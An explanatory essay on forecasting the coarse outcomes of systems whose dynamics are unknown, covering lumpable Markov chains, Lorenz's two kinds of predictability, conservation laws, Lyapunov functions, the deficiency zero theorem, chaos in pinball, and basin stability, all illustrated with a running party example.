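# Predicting the outcome of a system without understanding its dynamics

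## Outcomes, paths and levels of detail

Predicting the outcome of a system without understanding its dynamics means forecasting where a process will end, or its broad condition at some later date, without knowing the steps that lead there. People do this constantly. A cook knows that a pan of water on a lit stove will boil, but not where the first bubble will form. A passenger who doesn't know the route still expects a good driver to reach the airport, and spectators who can't predict the moves still expect a chess champion to beat an amateur. Physicists, meteorologists and economists also make such predictions, as do people who argue about where advanced AI is heading, since researchers still understand little of what happens inside AI systems.

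In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an ideal predictor, an intelligence that knows the position of everything and every force at work, and calculates the whole future from this knowledge. A coarse prediction leaves out nearly all of that detail and gives a single answer. Explaining what justifies that answer is difficult and requires some vocabulary.

### A party, described coarsely

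Suppose twenty guests are at a party at nine in the evening. The *state* of the party is a full description of it at one moment, including where each guest stands, what each is saying and how tired each one is. The *dynamics* are the rules by which one state leads to the next, whether or not anyone knows them, and they may involve chance. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states through the night, which is too detailed for a host to write down afterwards, let alone predict.

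A *coarse-graining* is a rule that sorts detailed states into classes. A neighbour who wants to sleep needs only two classes, "someone is still there" and "everyone has gone". Each covers an enormous number of detailed states that the neighbour has no reason to tell apart. "Everyone has gone" is a *coarse outcome*, a class of final states that count as the same for the question at hand. It is also an *endpoint*, because once the house reaches that condition, it stays in it for as long as the neighbour cares. A prediction's *time horizon* is the period it covers, say until two in the morning.

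The party is also a *partly controllable system*. The host can influence it by turning the music down, stopping the drinks or fetching coats, but cannot decide when a given guest leaves or be sure how the guests will react.

No single level of detail suits every purpose. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore describe a gas at several levels. The coarsest uses quantities for the whole system, such as pressure and volume. The next uses local densities, and a finer one uses the number of molecules in each small range of position and speed. Physicists have well-tested theories at more than one of these levels. An observer's instruments and interests determine which classes of states the observer starts with, but whether the current class is enough to predict later ones is a fact about the system.

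### Weather and climate

*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) identifies weather with the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate with the statistics of many such states over a long but finite time. Climate is thus a coarse description of the path the weather follows.

Day-to-day weather can be predicted only so far ahead. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, following the same laws, eventually become very different, and no instrument is precise enough to distinguish them at the start. Lorenz estimated that errors in the smallest air movements, which no model resolves, would within a day or so produce larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed. These would then double every three days, though the growth would slow as they approached the size of errors made by guessing. He concluded that an absolute limit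 of "a few weeks" seemed likely. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, put the practical limit at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than the historical averages for the place.

Lorenz then asked what remains predictable about climate, and distinguished two kinds of prediction. The first kind concerns the order in which states occur, such as whether the next winter will be colder than normal or the next century colder than this one. The second kind ignores that order and concerns the effect of a changed condition. His example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, where the prediction describes the climate under the doubled concentration but not whether the doubling will happen. Lorenz thought that people would really want the first kind and might have to settle for the second.

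Both of his kinds of predictability concern climate statistics, but later usage is wider. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* applies "predictability of the first kind" to any initial-condition problem, in which one measures the present state and works out the next ones. This includes forecasting tomorrow's weather. Climate scientists also call the second kind boundary-value or forced predictability. At the party, predicting who leaves next from who is yawning now is a problem of the first kind in this wider sense. Predicting how much earlier parties would end if the host stopped the music at midnight is a problem of the second kind, and a host with records of many parties could solve it without tracking individual guests.

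The second kind can fail too. Lorenz called a system intransitive if the same conditions permit more than one long-run climate. Which one prevails may then be a matter of chance, and there is no single "climate at doubled carbon dioxide" to predict. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but that some chaotic systems change their statistical behaviour unpredictably over time, and in others the statistics depend on the starting point.

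The two kinds of prediction are also in tension, which Lorenz thought perhaps unexpected. If slow features such as sea-surface temperature make next year predictable, next year will be atypical in a known way. A simulation of that year alone then gives a poor estimate of the long-run statistics, so anyone studying a changed condition has to run the model past the point where the calendar forecast stops working.

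Weather and climate forecasts are both subject to uncertainty from measurements and from outside influences such as volcanoes and human emissions. *Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Palmer and Hagedorn, 2006) therefore treats both as forecasts of probability distributions.

### When a coarse description runs by itself

A forecaster who has thrown away the details would like to run the coarse description forward without ever fetching them back. For one large family of systems, mathematicians know exactly when this is possible. In a *Markov chain* the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and on nothing earlier. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, call such a chain *lumpable* for a given sorting into classes if the sequence of classes is itself a Markov chain, with the same probabilities, whatever the starting point. Their test is short. Take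 any two classes A and B, and for each state k in A add up the probabilities of moving from k to the states in B:

p(k, B) = Σ p(k, s), summed over all s in B.

The chain is lumpable if and only if, for every choice of A and B, this total is the same for every k in A. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) extends the test to continuous-time chains, with rates in place of probabilities.

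We can follow one guest in steps of a quarter of an hour. State a is "in the kitchen", state b is "in the living room" and state c is "gone home", which is final. The neighbour's coarse-graining puts a and b in one class and c in another. If a guest in either room goes home with probability 0.2 per step, the test succeeds, and the neighbour needs only that number. The chance that the guest is still there after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, or about 11% after ten steps, regardless of which room the guest is in or how often they change rooms.

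The test fails if kitchen guests leave with probability 0.1 at each step, living-room guests leave with probability 0.3, and everyone stays in one room until they go home. If a guest is equally likely to start in either room, the chance of leaving in the first step is still 0.2. But living-room guests go home sooner, so anyone still present is increasingly likely to be in the kitchen. The chance of leaving falls to 0.1875 in the second step and about 0.12 by the tenth. The class "still there" is therefore not enough to predict whether a guest will leave in the next step, because the chance also depends on how long the guest has been in that class.

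The effect on the outcome is large. Ten guests start in each room at nine o'clock and decide independently whether to leave. If the leaving probability is 0.2 in both rooms, the house is empty by two in the morning with probability 0.79. If it is 0.1 in one room and 0.3 in the other, that probability falls to 0.27, even though the average leaving probability on the first step is the same. In the second case, a neighbour who extrapolated from the departure rate early in the evening would greatly overestimate the chance that the house is empty by two.

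Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, nice or snowy. The chance that the next day is nice is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so rainy and snowy days can share a class, "bad weather". Nice and snowy days cannot share a class, because the chance of rain the next day is 1/2 after a nice day and 1/4 after a snowy one.

A chain that fails the test may still follow a coarse rule from some starting distributions, a property that Kemeny and Snell call weak lumpability. Suppose the two rooms have leaving probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the remaining guests spread evenly across both rooms after every step. If the guests also start evenly spread, the coarse figure of 0.2 is right at every step. If they all start in the kitchen, it is wrong for the first step. A coarse rule can therefore be accurate because of a mixture that nobody was tracking, and become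 inaccurate when that mixture changes.

The usual fix is to refine the classes. In the two-room party, recording which room the guest is in, as well as whether they are present, restores the Markov property. Shalizi and Moore propose a general account of good coarse states, in which observers start with the variables they can see, find patterns those variables don't explain, and add variables until the current class is enough to predict later ones.

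The same idea applies to control. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare a self-contained coarse level to software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b and not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They call a level causally closed if interventions on coarse variables are enough to guarantee results in other coarse variables. *Emergence (2025)*, a survey of the concept across the sciences, describes this as control without any knowledge of lower-level information. Few real parties come close to having control without such knowledge. Rosas and colleagues also warn that a complete description of the parts may not reveal which coarse levels are self-contained, and they give deep learning models as a dramatic example.

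### Coarse and still unpredictable

Coarse questions can still be hard to answer. A coin toss has only two outcomes, one bit of information, and people use it because they cannot predict it. The starting motions that give heads lie so close to those that give tails that a tiny change in the flick of the thumb can change the result. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) found from 350,757 flips that knowing the starting side helps a little. The total over many tosses is easier to predict. A thousand tosses of a fair coin give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time.

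Lumpability does not help with the single toss either. It guarantees that the coarse probabilities are correct, and a correct probability can be 0.5.

Conversely, a system may have no shortcut at full detail but have one when described coarsely. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once by a fixed rule, based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some are thought to be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to compute a million steps. For each rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a way to group cells and a new rule for the groups, such that running the original rule and then grouping gives the same result as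 grouping first and then running the new rule. They succeeded for 240 of the 256. They could not tell whether they failed on the other 16 for a fundamental reason or because they lacked computing power.

Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells is replaced by one cell that is 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state. Changing the discarded details can alter the original automaton's later course without limit, but it doesn't affect the blocks. But nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible. Rule 110, the one elementary rule with such a proof, simplified this far only in a trivial way, which relies on the five-cell pattern 01010 never appearing after the start.

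### The price of coarseness

That last prediction is always correct and almost worthless. Shalizi and Moore describe the extreme case, in which a forecaster lumps all possible states into a single class and predicts that the system will remain in it. Widening a class can never lower its probability, so a forecaster can make a prediction as safe as desired by making it less informative. Lorenz's safest climate forecast is somewhat like this. He thought that one could "almost surely" do well a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not yet have begun.

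We can quantify the exchange using the party with a leaving probability of 0.2 in both rooms. A standard measure of how much someone learns from a true statement is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability they gave it beforehand.

| Forecast | Probability | Information if true |
|---|---|---|
| Empty by midnight | 0.24 | 2.1 bits |
| Last guest leaves between 1 and 2 a.m. | 0.23 | 2.1 bits |
| Empty by 2 a.m. | 0.79 | 0.33 bits |
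| Empty by 4 a.m. | 0.96 | 0.06 bits |
| Empty eventually | 1 | 0 bits |

However, bits do not measure usefulness. A neighbour who has to get up at six may care a lot about the forecast for two o'clock and not at all about whether the last guest left on an even or an odd minute, even though knowing that would provide a full bit of information. A good coarse-graining separates outcomes that would lead someone to make different decisions.

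### What a testable coarse prediction fixes

A prediction can be definite without specifying the exact outcome. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game. A vast number of final positions would confirm this prediction, and a vast number of others would refute it. But the forecaster has to decide before the event which outcomes count. If a guest is asleep on the sofa at two in the morning, the neighbour and the host may disagree about whether everyone has gone, and a forecaster who decides afterwards can claim to have been right either way.

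A prediction's time horizon matters as much as the class of outcomes it names. A party that is still going doesn't disprove "the party will end", but adding a deadline, as in "the house will be empty by two", means the prediction can be proved wrong. If the claim is about an endpoint, the forecaster should also say how long the condition must last, because a house that is empty at two and full again at half past has not reached an endpoint.

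The forecast also needs a numerical probability, because "the house will probably be empty by two" is compatible with anything. One late party would not refute a forecast of 0.79, but a hundred comparable parties would test it. If only about 27 of them ended in time, the neighbour should drop the figure and start asking which room people were in.

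## Why some endpoints can be known when the dynamics are not

The neighbour based the figures for the party on a leaving probability, which is already a small model of how guests behave. Forecasters often know less. They may not know how fast anything in a system happens but still have good reason to expect a particular endpoint, because they know some other fact about the system. Only a few kinds of fact can justify such an expectation, and each supports only some forecasts.

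### Totals that cannot change

An engineer can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without studying the gears. The machine is supposed to deliver energy forever without taking any in, but the total energy of a closed system does not change. Energy is a *conserved quantity*, a total that stays constant however the parts of a system rearrange. To rule out an outcome this way, a forecaster needs to know that the total is constant and that the outcome would require a different total.

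In a simple chemical example, two substances, A and B, combine into C, and C breaks up again into A and B. Each unit of C contains one unit of A and one of B, so the amount of A plus the amount of C never changes, and neither does B plus C. If a sealed flask starts with 3 units of A, 2 of B and no C, it will never hold more than 2 units of C, and at least 1 unit of A will always remain, however fast the reactions run. These fixed totals still allow any amount of C between 0 and 2, and narrowing that range requires another fact.

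A limit on a system's total contents can be enough to determine its outcome. *Adding species to chemical reaction networks* (2021) analyses a closed system of three substances that can stand for food, prey and predators in a tank. Prey turn food into more prey, predators turn prey into more predators, and dead predators become food, so the total stays constant. Predators increase only while the amount of prey is above a threshold, which equals the predators' death rate divided by the rate at which they catch prey. If the total in the tank is no larger than this threshold, the prey can never exceed it, and the predators die out whatever the starting mix and however fast the prey eat.

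If the total is above the threshold, the three amounts approach a single equilibrium at which all of them persist. Proving this takes more than conservation, because the proof must also rule out endless cycles. In the version of the model that leaves out the food and lets the prey breed without limit, prey and predators do rise and fall forever, and the size of the swings depends on the starting numbers.

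Conservation arguments fail when the system is not closed. Adding material to the tank changes the total, and a "perpetual motion" toy that runs for years in a shop window may be drawing energy from a battery.

### Quantities that can only fall

A pendulum swinging in air will end up hanging straight down. Physicists can show this with a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state of a system a number. This number never rises as the system moves, has a lowest possible value, and stays constant only if the system is at rest.

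For the pendulum, the energy is such a function. Take a weight of mass m on a rigid rod of length l, with θ for the angle from straight down, ω for the speed at which that angle changes, and g for the strength of gravity. The energy is

E = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ).

Newton's law gives ml² dω/dt = −mgl sin θ − cω, where the positive number c measures friction. Working out how E changes over time, the terms with sin θ cancel, leaving

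dE/dt = −cω².

The energy therefore falls whenever the pendulum is moving. At the end of each swing ω is zero for an instant, but gravity immediately sets the weight moving again. E can stay constant only if the weight is still and gravity doesn't turn it, so it must be either hanging straight down or balanced exactly upright, where the slightest knock would make it fall.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the value of c. Friction doesn't even have to be proportional to speed, as long as it always opposes the motion. The same reasoning shows that a pendulum released from rest at 60 degrees will never swing out further than 60 degrees. But it can't be used to predict when the pendulum will stop, which happens sooner in honey than in air. If someone pushes the pendulum hard enough to go over the top, the number of full turns also depends on the friction. The forecast is possible only because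 "hanging still" counts as the same outcome however many turns the pendulum makes.

In a grandfather clock, a falling weight gives the pendulum a small push on each swing, which replaces the energy lost to friction. A forecaster who noticed the friction but not the weight would predict that the pendulum will stop, but it keeps swinging as long as someone winds the clock. A falling quantity may also have several low points, in which case the system will settle, but the fall alone doesn't determine where. For example, a ball rolling over ground with several hollows will come to rest, but it could do so in any of them.

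### Systems that forget where they started

Many systems never come to rest but still have predictable long-run behaviour. Suppose the party guests stay all night and only move between two rooms. In each quarter of an hour, a guest in the kitchen moves to the living room with probability 0.2, and a guest in the living room moves to the kitchen with probability 0.1. If p is the probability that a guest is in the living room now, the probability a quarter of an hour later is

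0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

This rule leaves only p = 2/3 unchanged, and any distance from 2/3 is multiplied by 0.7 at each step. After ten steps, the probability of being in the living room is 0.676 for a guest who started there and 0.648 for a guest who started in the kitchen. After twenty steps, at two in the morning, the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001. A neighbour who doesn't know where anyone started can then expect two thirds of the twenty guests, about 13, to be in the living room and the rest in the kitchen.

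The neighbour can know that the starting point will stop mattering without knowing the exact probabilities. Whichever room a guest is in, the chance of being in the kitchen at the next step is at least 0.1 and the chance of being in the living room is at least 0.2. So 0.3 of the next step's probability is the same for both rooms, and only the remaining 0.7 can depend on where the guest is now. Mathematicians use the same argument for chains with enormous numbers of states, where they may know a minimum for some of the probabilities and little else. Finding the long-run shares requires more information, which a long record of where guests have been will supply.

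Forgetting fails if nobody ever changes rooms, because the final shares are the starting ones. It also fails if all the guests swap rooms after every song, because the starting room and the number of songs determine where each guest is. Forgetting still works if living-room guests have a steady chance of moving to the kitchen and nobody ever leaves it, because everyone ends up there wherever they started. The two rooms must also be adequate classes in the sense of lumpability. They would not be if some guests were cooks who hardly ever left the kitchen.

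A system can also forget its starting state too slowly for the long-run shares to be useful. If the two probabilities were 0.002 and 0.001, the long-run shares would still be 1/3 and 2/3, but the influence of the starting room would take about 230 steps, or 58 hours, to fall by half, which is much longer than the party would last. Using the long-run shares therefore requires evidence that mixing is fast enough and that the probabilities will stay the same for long enough.

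### A final event with a steady chance

A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of surviving each minute, no matter how long it has already survived. Its chance of surviving an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. We can therefore predict that it will almost certainly have decayed by this time tomorrow.

But the moment of decay is very uncertain. The atom has a 5% chance of decaying in the first four and a half seconds and a 5% chance of lasting more than four minutes and 19 seconds. Watching it for longer doesn't make the moment easier to predict, because an atom that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to decay in the next second as a new one.

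The long-range forecast assumes that decay is permanent and that the chance of decay stays steady. A minimum chance is enough for the second assumption. If the chance of decay in each minute is at least one half, the chance of surviving an hour is at most 2⁻⁶⁰, even if the true chance varies from minute to minute.

The second premise is easy to overstate. Suppose that one atom in a million is of another kind, with a half-life of a day, and that nobody can tell the two kinds apart. An atom picked at random then survives the hour with a probability of about one in a million, roughly a trillion times 2⁻⁶⁰. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the atom is of the other kind. A forecaster who is only 99.9999% sure of the half-life therefore cannot justify a forecast of 2⁻⁶⁰.

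An event that has some chance of happening every minute may still never happen if that chance shrinks fast enough. If the chance is 1/4 in the first minute, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the probability that the event never happens is one half. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the event is certain to happen eventually, but the probability that it has not happened after an hour is still 1 in 61. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying each minute doesn't shrink as it ages, but a company's risk of failure might.

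### Structure without rates

Chemists often know which reactions take place in a mixture before they know how fast each one runs. In the 1970s the chemical engineers Horn, Jackson and Feinberg proved the *deficiency zero theorem*, which shows that the list of reactions alone is sometimes enough to predict how a mixture will behave.

It applies to mixtures that follow *mass-action kinetics*, in which a reaction's speed is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the substances it consumes. The reaction from A + B to C runs at speed k₁ab, where a and b are the concentrations of A and B, and k₁ is a rate constant. A *complex* is the combination of substances at either end of a reaction arrow, here A + B or C. A reaction network is *weakly reversible* if, after following any arrow, one can follow further arrows back to the complex where that arrow began. A *compatibility class* contains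 all the mixtures with the same conserved totals, such as all those with 3 units of A and C combined and 2 units of B and C combined.

Yu and Craciun (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Chemical Reaction Systems*, define the *deficiency* δ of a network as

δ = m − ℓ − s.

Here m is the number of complexes, ℓ is the number of separate pieces in the diagram of arrows, and s is the number of independent ways the reactions can change the mixture. If a weakly reversible network has deficiency zero, then for any positive rate constants every compatibility class has exactly one equilibrium in which all the substances are present. The mixture also returns to that equilibrium after a small disturbance. *Which small reaction networks are multistationary?* (2016) also gives the second half of the theorem, which is that a network with deficiency zero has no equilibrium with all the substances present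 if it is not weakly reversible. In the simplest case, A turns into B and cannot turn back, so A runs out.

For A + B reacting reversibly to form C, the network has two complexes in one connected piece. The backward reaction undoes the forward one, so there is only one independent change. The deficiency is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the theorem applies. In the flask that started with 3 units of A and 2 of B, the amount of C at equilibrium is 1.27 if the two rate constants are equal, 1.84 if the forward constant is ten times the backward one, and 0.41 if it is a tenth as large. The rate constants therefore determine where the equilibrium is, but not how many equilibria there are or whether the mixture returns to equilibrium.

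The theorem isn't needed to reach this conclusion for such a small network. Baez and Biamonte (2011), in *Network Theory (Part 18)*, acknowledge the same about their own example, which uses molecules made of two identical atoms. The theorem is more useful for a network that Yu and Craciun analyse, which has four substances, six reactions and four coupled equations. That network has five complexes in two pieces and three independent changes, so its deficiency is 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, and the same conclusion holds for every choice of the six rate constants.

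The theorem works by guaranteeing a Lyapunov function. Horn and Jackson studied *complex-balanced* equilibria, at which the reactions produce each complex exactly as fast as they consume it. They showed that if a system has one, with concentrations x₁*, x₂* and so on, then the quantity

L = Σ xᵢ(ln xᵢ − ln xᵢ* − 1)

falls until the mixture reaches equilibrium. Normally chemists would need the rate constants to find out whether a system is complex-balanced. A weakly reversible network with deficiency zero is complex-balanced whatever they are, so a chemist can be sure that a falling quantity exists without being able to calculate it.

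#### A gap in the argument

Horn and Jackson claimed in 1972 that every mixture of this kind reaches its equilibrium if all the substances are present at the start. Two years later Horn realised they had not proved it. L stays finite as a substance disappears, so L could in principle keep falling while one concentration drifted towards zero and the mixture never reached the equilibrium. The claim became known as the *global attractor conjecture*.

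Mathematicians closed the gap for particular families of networks, including those whose diagram is in one piece, such as one linking A + B and C. The general case has taken much longer. Craciun proposed a proof in 2015 and has since completed it in a revised version. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of related conjectures. Feliu wrote that month, in *Persistence of bounded trajectories in positively transverse reaction networks* (2026), that all of these proofs still awaited validation by other mathematicians.

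Ten days later, Lv, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems*, gave a proof for the narrower class in which each reaction and its reverse run at the same rate at equilibrium. They produced it with AI models, building on OpenAI's work, and checked every formal step with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, though readers still have to check that the formal definitions match the chemistry. More than fifty years after the original claim, a system's return to equilibrium after a small disturbance is therefore better established than its arrival there from any starting point.

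#### One reaction more

The *Schlögl network* shows what happens when the deficiency is not zero. It has one substance, X, and two reversible reactions. In the first, X enters and leaves the mixture. In the second, two units of X help to make a third, and three units can revert to two. The four complexes ("nothing", X, 2X and 3X) form two connected pieces, and every reaction changes only the amount of X, so the deficiency is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1.

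With the rate constants in *Adding species to chemical reaction networks*, the concentration x obeys

dx/dt = −x³ + 6x² − 11x + 6 = −(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The mixture can settle at x = 1 or x = 3, depending on where it starts. From 1.9 it falls to 1, and from 2.1 it rises to 3. But if all four rate constants are 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = (1 − x)(1 + x²), and every mixture goes to x = 1. The reactions are the same in both cases, so a chemist can't tell from the list of reactions alone which behaviour to expect. When the deficiency is one, the theorem no longer excludes two stable states, but they need not occur.

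The first reaction alone has deficiency 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so it has a single equilibrium whatever its rates. A chemist who had overlooked the second reaction would confidently predict that equilibrium. The prediction therefore requires a complete list of reactions, and it also depends on outside conditions. *Thermodynamic Space of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2024) treats the Schlögl network as an open system, where the surroundings keep the supply of two other substances fixed.

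The theorem also assumes a well-mixed solution with very many molecules. When there are only a few, as there may be inside a cell, chance keeps the concentrations fluctuating. Yu and Craciun report that a complex-balanced system then has a unique long-run distribution of molecule numbers. For systems without complex balance, researchers conjecture that weak reversibility alone is enough to make the numbers keep returning to earlier values, with a finite average wait. *A proof of the chemical recurrence conjecture in two dimensions* (2026) addresses one case, and notes that complex balance is a restrictive condition that researchers can rarely confirm in practice.

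### What chaos destroys and what survives it

In all these examples, the forecaster didn't know the rules or the rates. In a *chaotic* system, a forecaster can know the rules perfectly and still be unable to predict the trajectory, because tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified pinball table, where a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm.

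Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If the aim is off by a small amount db, the point of impact shifts by an angle dθ = db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles that angle, so the true path and the intended one leave the disk 2dθ apart. By the next disk, at least L away, the distance between them is at least

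2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the starting error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the centre of the next disk, the other could miss the disk.

More precise measurements barely extend the forecast. With an initial error of a thousandth of a millimetre, a forecaster can no longer predict the ball's path after six or seven bounces. Improving the precision ten thousand times, to the width of an atom, adds only about six more bounces. Heninger argues that quantum mechanics prevents any further gain, because measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain.

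The error in the ball's speed does not grow in this way. Without friction, the ball keeps the same speed after every bounce, so a forecaster who knows the speed to within 1% at the start always knows it to within 1%. It is also fairly safe to forecast that the ball will leave the disks sooner or later, because after each bounce some directions lead out through a gap. As with the atom, the forecaster is uncertain about when this will happen.

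A gas in a sealed, insulated container is a much larger version of the frictionless table. The molecules collide constantly, and knowledge of their individual positions soon becomes useless. But the collisions don't change the number of molecules or their total energy E, and the container fixes the volume V. For a thin gas of single atoms, the pressure once the gas has settled is two thirds of E/V, so it can be predicted without knowing where any molecule is. A 1% error in the energy produces a 1% error in the predicted pressure, whether the forecast is for an hour or a year ahead. Why the gas spreads evenly is a separate matter, which depends on how many of its possible arrangements look alike.

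Other things can persist besides conserved totals. Many chaotic systems, such as the climate, have predictable statistics. Living things preserve some very small details by copying them, so a bacterium's DNA can affect its descendants long after the motion of the water around it has become irrelevant. An error that grows exponentially also isn't always a sign of chaos. If a biologist counts 500 bacteria to within 2% and they double every hour, the error after ten hours can exceed 10,000 bacteria, but the population is then about 512,000, so the estimate is still good to within 2%.

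Heninger wrote about pinball to show that even an arbitrarily intelligent predictor faces limits. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments prove too much, because they would also apply to humans, who have to plan in the same chaotic world. The calculation does limit how far ahead anyone can predict the bounces of an untouched ball, but a player isn't limited in the same way because they can act again between bounces. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that send it back to them, so they rarely need to know what it would do among the disks.

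Each of these forecasts depends on knowing something about the system other than its dynamics. Someone who knows only that a sealed box contains something complicated can't say whether its contents will settle down, cycle or explode. If they learn that it contains a gas with a fixed energy, they can predict the pressure, and if they learn that it contains a pendulum with nothing driving it, they can predict that the pendulum will stop. Without the dynamics, they can predict only what this information determines. If the information is wrong, because of a hidden battery or a reaction missing from the list, the forecast will look just as well founded as before.

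## Attractors, basins and tipping points

When a ball rolls over ground with several hollows, its starting point and any pushes along the way determine which hollow it comes to rest in. Mathematicians call the bottom of each hollow an *attractor*, meaning a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's *basin of attraction* contains all the starting states from which the system ends up there. For the ball, this is the ground that slopes down to the hollow.

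In an attractor analysis, the analyst chooses variables that describe the system's state, finds the attractors, maps their basins, estimates where the system is now, and asks what could push it across a boundary between basins. If these steps succeed, the analyst can predict the endpoint without calculating the path to it.

### One equation with two endpoints

A single equation can illustrate every step:

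dx/dt = x − x³ + h.

Here x is the state and h is a constant push towards larger values. We can picture x as the position of a marble on a track with two dips. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) cover such a track in honey. The honey takes away the marble's momentum, so its position alone determines where it goes next.

The marble can rest only where dx/dt is zero, which with h = 0 happens at −1, 0 and +1. Between −1 and 0, dx/dt is negative, so x falls towards −1. Between 0 and +1 it is positive, so x rises towards +1. From further out, x also moves back towards −1 or +1, so these two states are the attractors. A marble placed exactly at 0 would stay there, but the slightest nudge would send it away, so 0 is the boundary between the basins.

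With h = 0.2, the attractors lie at about −0.88 and 1.09, and the boundary moves to about −0.21. If starting points are spread evenly from −2 to 2, about 55% of them, or (2 + 0.21)/4, end at the right-hand attractor.

A forecaster who measures the marble's position as −0.5, with an error of at most 0.1, can be sure it will end on the left. If the measurement is −0.25 with the same error, the endpoint is uncertain. The forecaster doesn't need to know how thick the honey is, because thicker honey only multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by a smaller positive number. This slows the marble but doesn't move the attractors or the boundary.

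The choice of variables is easy to get wrong. In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer replaces the honey with slight friction, so that the particle keeps its momentum. If it starts at rest a little way up the right-hand slope, it settles in the right dip. From higher up, it has enough energy to cross the central hump once and settles on the left, and from higher still it crosses twice and settles on the right. The endpoint also depends on the starting speed, so an analyst who recorded only the position would see identical readings lead to different endpoints and would have to add speed to the state.

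### Attractors that keep moving

An attractor can be a single state or a set of states. A *fixed point* is a single state in which the system stays, such as the marble at −1. A *limit cycle* is a repeating loop of states, such as the swing of a grandfather clock's pendulum, which returns to its usual size after a small knock. On a *chaotic attractor*, the system never repeats itself but remains within a limited set of states.

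A cycle that repeats is not necessarily an attractor. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (Le and Gandhi, 2024) gives the example of a rule that replaces x with 1 − x at each step. If x starts at 0.3, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. If it starts at 0.31, it alternates between 0.31 and 0.69 and never gets closer to the first cycle. The cycle depends on the starting value, so a forecaster can't ignore where the system began.

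Sommerer adds a regular outside force to his particle, which makes the motion in each dip chaotic at the strength he chose. As with the pinball, even a very precise measurement soon stops being enough to predict the exact motion. But the particle stays in its dip, so a forecaster can still predict the coarse outcome, which is whether the particle will be on the left attractor or the right one.

### Measuring a basin by sampling

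In the marble's case, the boundary is a single point that anyone can calculate. A power grid may have hundreds of variables, and nobody can draw its basins. Menck and colleagues therefore proposed measuring only a basin's size, which they call *basin stability*. The analyst chooses a region of starting states, draws N of them at random, runs each one until its destination is clear, and counts the number M that reach the attractor. The estimate is S = M/N, with a standard error of

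√(S(1 − S)/N).

With 500 runs, the standard error is always below 0.023. For the marble at h = 0.2, that many runs would give the right-hand share as 55%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that the number of variables does not appear in the standard error formula, because the procedure ignores the basin's shape. An analyst needs a simulator, or an experiment that can start from many states, but need not understand why the system ends where it does.

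Basin stability can contradict the usual local test, which measures how quickly a system recovers from a tiny disturbance, because fast recovery from small disturbances doesn't guarantee recovery from large ones. Menck and colleagues applied both measures to simulated networks of 100 oscillators that could all swing in step, each linked to eight others on average. As they rewired more links at random, the networks became more stable by the local test, but their basin stability fell, meaning they recovered from a smaller share of large disturbances. The local test alone suggests that power grids and brains, whose parts often need to stay in step, should look like random networks, but real ones are much more regular. Menck and colleagues conjecture that real networks are a compromise between the two kinds of stability, though the simulations can't confirm how those networks arose.

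The estimate depends on the range from which starting states are sampled. At h = 0.2, the marble's right-hand basin makes up 55% of the range from −2 to 2, 60% of the range from −1 to 1, and 21% of the range from −1 to 0. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), which applies the method to climate systems that can tip one another, requires starting states that cover the chosen space well and uniformly. Such coverage makes the estimate of the basin's volume accurate, but real disturbances may be far from uniform. Menck and colleagues acknowledge that basin stability contains no information about these disturbances, and suggest combining it with a realistic distribution of them.

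Random sampling can also miss a small basin. If an attractor draws in one in a thousand starting points, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 runs will reach it. This is a serious weakness if the rare outcome is the one the analyst fears most.

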